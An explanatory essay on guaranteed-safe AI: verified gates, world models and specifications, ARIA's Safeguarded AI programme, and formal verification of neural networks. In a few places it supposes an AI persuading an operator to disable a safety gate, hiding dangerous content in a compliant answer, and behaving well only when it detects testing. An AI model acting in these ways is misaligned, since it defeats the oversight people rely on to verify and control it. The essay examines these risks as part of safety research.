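Under Dalrymple and colleagues' plan, a gate could pass on an AI system's proposed settings for a power grid, for example, only if the verifier can show that they meet the specification. Nobody would then need to understand or trust the AI system. But the proof covers only what goes through the gate. If the system could persuade an operator to switch the gate off, the proof would not apply unless the world model had included that possibility.

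### Can anyone describe the world well enough?

Doubts about provably safe AGI are older than these proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was unconvinced that such a system was feasible. He pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

Later critics have concentrated on more ordinary gaps in what a proof would cover. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers several of them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Andrew Dickson had given the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults. They had no guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't make the software fail. Dickson expected proofs about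 AI in the physical world to cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of it. This is Fetzer's objection to program verification, applied to much more complicated systems.

Ammann replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. A cautious model allows for everything that could really happen, and some things that couldn't. If every outcome it allows is safe, whatever really happens will be safe too.

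This reply is logically sound, but somebody still has to know that the model leaves nothing out. Ammann suggests that a check on viruses could compare every protein a virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which may be acceptable. But biologists would have to determine whether it covers every way a virus can enter a cell, because no theorem can settle that. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal in biology would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

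Building a world model takes a lot of work, even in better-understood fields. One team that wanted to use AI safely in the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 people in the industry to help it model the supply chain.

AI could learn the world model from data instead. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI agents that learn to predict their surroundings and build a symbolic version that people can analyse formally. However, a model that predicts well may still be unsafe to plan with. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in observation, memory or evaluation can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself. A planner that searches for actions with good predicted results may also pick the very actions for which the predictions are wrong.

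Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. Writing them down is an advantage, as it was for seL4, but the assumptions may still be false.

### Nobody has defined "harmless"

Tegmark and Omohundro suggested starting with properties that are easier to specify than "don't drive humanity extinct", for example, that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A specification for a general-purpose chatbot is much harder to write.

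Suppose a company wants to prove that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases. Whether advice does harm also depends on facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The company could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.

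A simpler substitute, such as a ban on listed phrases, might work until a capable system had a reason to get round it. Dalrymple and colleagues link this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

Ammann, one of the main advocates of guaranteed safe AI, replies that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. For a power grid, it can list the conditions that the grid must never enter. Ammann recommends guaranteed safe AI for electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well, but considers it unpromising for proving that chatbots are safe, because natural language is too open-ended.

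### How strong would the guarantee be?

Dickson thought supporters of these plans were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British government programme in this area, objected that Dalrymple and colleagues don't need a zero failure rate, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they wrote about what an AGI provably could not do.

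A small probability of error can add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then the system will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

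Critics expect useful guarantees to last only a short time. In response, Ammann proposes two controllers, an advanced one and a simpler, more cautious backup. The verifier has to show only that, for the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a condition from which the backup could return it to safety. If it can't show this, the backup takes over. This makes the proof much easier if engineers can build a working backup and switch to it in time, which is more plausible for a power grid than for a conversation.

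An intelligent system might also hide something dangerous inside an answer that meets the specification. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. But most engineering problems have many acceptable answers, and for those Ammann would instead limit how much choice the system has.

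Dickson also asked how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. A buyer would then have to trust the people who made and inspected that hardware.

Critics expected AI to help with writing proofs but not with world models and specifications, or at least not soon enough. AI now helps with proofs, as they predicted, but its biggest successes there so far have been in mathematics and software, where people already had precise definitions or could write them.

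### Where the plans stand in late 2026

The best-funded test of these ideas is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of persuading people to release powerful AI only behind verified gates.

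In *Safeguarded AI*, an updated plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on such gates has become less likely. AI has also advanced faster than expected, so the programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building tools for writing and checking proofs. The programme's first applications will be in cybersecurity.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gate can't protect anyone from an AI system that its user runs without one. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove things about widely used software and hardware. One aim is to contain AI agents. The programme is due to end in 2027.

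For now, ARIA has moved its main effort from gates around powerful AI to software that AI can help people verify. It hasn't given up on physical systems, and its change of direction doesn't show that the original plan was impossible.

### What a proof about a neural network looks like

Researchers have also proved things about neural networks themselves, though mostly about small ones. The most common property is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input alters the network's answer. For an image x₀ and a maximum change ε, the specification is

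for every image x, if no pixel of x differs from x₀ by more than ε, the network gives x and x₀ the same label

This kind of robustness is a modest property because it concerns only one image and the original label may be wrong. For example, a network that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust.

Many networks consist of units that add up their inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and pass on the total if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. Each unit is therefore either on or off. Once somebody fixes which units are on, the whole network reduces to simple sums, and a computer can quickly find its highest and lowest outputs. The difficulty is the number of combinations. A network with 100 units has up to

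2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰

patterns of on and off. Checking a billion patterns a second would take about 40 trillion years.

Verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating bounds, and they split the problem into cases only when the bounds are too loose. Suppose a change x to an image can be anything from −1 to 1, and the network has two units. Unit a passes on x if x is positive, and unit b passes on −x if −x is positive. The label stays the same as long as

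y = 1.5 − a − b

is positive.

| Case | a | b | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| all x from −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| x is at least 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x is at most 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

The first row doesn't show whether the label can change, because the bound allows both units to reach 1 at once, which can't happen. After one split, both cases have a positive bound, so the label never changes. Larger networks may need an enormous number of splits.

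### Why some of these proofs may have to be long

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given region makes such a network break a given rule, so this difficulty isn't just a weakness of current methods. A problem is in NP if anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, here by running the network on the input said to break the rule. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

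The result holds because a network can encode a logical formula. Inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false. A unit that receives 1 − p − q outputs 1 when p and q are both 0, meaning "p or q" is false, and outputs 0 otherwise. More units of this kind can encode a long formula, and others can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Finding an input that gives a certain output then means finding values that make the formula true.

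Like some mathematical proofs that people later formalised, the original proof of this theorem had flaws. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired them in 2021 and showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single layer of units.

A single failing input is enough to show that a network isn't robust, but a proof that it is robust may have to be much longer. Most complexity theorists expect that, in any proof system, some true claims of robustness have no reasonably short proof, meaning one whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Real networks may be easier to verify than these worst cases, but a network's robustness doesn't guarantee that a proof of manageable length exists.

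### How large are the networks?

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in Lisbon. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of the networks in the previous round, which ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and some of its problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. A network's inclusion in the list doesn't mean that anyone solved all the problems about it.

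Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The competition's two pure image transformers had between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers had kept them small, and the networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many.

One set of problems does concern chatbots, and one of its aims is to check that a chatbot recognises when someone asks whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The researchers made reworded versions of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier had to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. But a new wording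 may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers or the one that would write the reply.

Other problems resemble guaranteed safe AI on a small scale. In one set, each problem combines a controller, a description of the system it controls and a safety rule in a single network. The verifier has to show that, for every state within fixed limits, the rule holds and the system stays in the safe region. These networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe the state. The three-part plan therefore already works for some small systems, but how far it can scale is an open question.

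The winning verifier in 2025, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, proving that the property held in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082. The organisers gave 10 points for a right answer and took away 150 for a wrong one, so answering raised a verifier's expected score only if the answer was more than 93.75% likely to be right. For most problems, nobody knew the right answer beforehand. If one verifier reported a proof, the organisers accepted it unless another found a valid counterexample. This is a weaker test than having a kernel check a written derivation. The organisers also included networks with known failures to catch verifiers that wrongly reported a proof.

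### Rounding errors

A proof can fail for a real network even when the mathematics is right, because computers round numbers. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard examined verifiers that ignored floating-point rounding errors, and found inputs that changed a network's answer even though the verifier had certified that none existed. Dániel Zombori and colleagues later showed that someone could deliberately design a network whose failures a verifier would miss. In these cases, the description of the system didn't match the real system. Bentley's proof about binary search had the same problem because it assumed exact addition.

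Some verifiers now allow for rounding. But different chips may add the same numbers in different orders, so a proof about a network on one machine may not hold on another. Kaulen and colleagues encountered this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples that worked on one computer failed on another. They published a second set of results that allowed a difference of one in a million, in which two verifiers swapped places in the ranking.

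### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried to get shorter proofs by first working out how a network does its job. They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. In their main example, the list had four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there were

64⁴ = 16,777,216

possible lists. The simplest proof of the network's accuracy runs it on every list and counts the right answers. This gives the exact figure, but it would be hopeless for a language model.

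The transformer works roughly by giving most weight to the largest number and copying it to the output. A proof that uses this fact can examine how the network handles small groups of numbers, instead of running the network on every list. Gross and colleagues devised 102 kinds of proof and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs usually guaranteed a lower accuracy, even though the network's actual accuracy was the same. The guarantee fell less when a proof used a more faithful account of how the network worked.

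The main obstacle was the parts of the network that the explanation left out. Suppose a calculation has 100 leftover terms, each 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.1 in size. A proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for a total of 1. In a network with many layers, these allowances build up, and the guarantee may become useless even if the network almost never makes a mistake.

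These results support Tegmark and Omohundro's hope that understanding a network can make proofs about it shorter. But the task, finding the largest of four numbers, was tiny and could be specified exactly.

### Is there an unwritten proof to believe in?

Nobody has an accepted informal proof that a large language model is harmless, so experts have had no proof to check. The 17 people who signed Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, including some of the best-known researchers in AI, were endorsing a research plan. Their support is evidence that the plan is worth trying, but it shouldn't raise a buyer's confidence in a particular AI model the way three experts' approval of a proof would.

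Tegmark and Omohundro offer a more general argument, based on Gödel's completeness theorem. They argue that because computers have a finite number of states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated.

If an AI model runs on a finite computer that is described exactly, any true and precisely stated property of it could in principle be proved by going through every state. But this assumes the property is true, which is what the buyer wants to find out. The proof may also be far too long. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions, far more than the number of steps that Pelc estimates the whole universe could check. Some networks will have much shorter proofs, but Gödel's theorem doesn't guarantee one. The theorem also can't be applied to "the chatbot is harmless" until somebody has turned that phrase into a formula.

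If a network passes a billion random tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a billion inputs of the same kind. This may be a good reason to use the network, but it isn't evidence that a short proof of its safety exists.

The best case for optimism comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that there is a reason for every apparent outrageous coincidence in mathematics. In 2025 Eric Neyman of the Center set out a version of this idea for computer circuits.

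Take a random circuit that turns each string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits, and never turns two different strings into the same one. Now ask whether any string that ends in n zeros becomes another string that ends in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million strings end in ten zeros, and each has about one chance in 1,024 of becoming another such string. One would expect about 1,024 cases. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffling of the strings, the probability of no cases at all is roughly

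e⁻¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵

A circuit with no such cases would therefore be very surprising. Neyman conjectures that every circuit with this property has a reasonably short explanation, which a single fast program can check. The program must also reject every proposed explanation for at least 99% of random circuits, so that it can't just accept everything.

If something similar holds for neural networks, people who see a striking regularity in a network's behaviour could expect it to have a short explanation, even if nobody has found one yet. That would come closer to justifying belief in an unwritten proof than anything else in this field. But the conjecture is about random circuits, and a trained network isn't random. The explanation also needn't be a proof, since the checking program may wrongly accept a few circuits that lack the property. Even a correct explanation might be a reason not to release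 the network. Dalrymple and colleagues worry about AI systems that detect when someone is testing them, and a network might behave well in every test for that reason.
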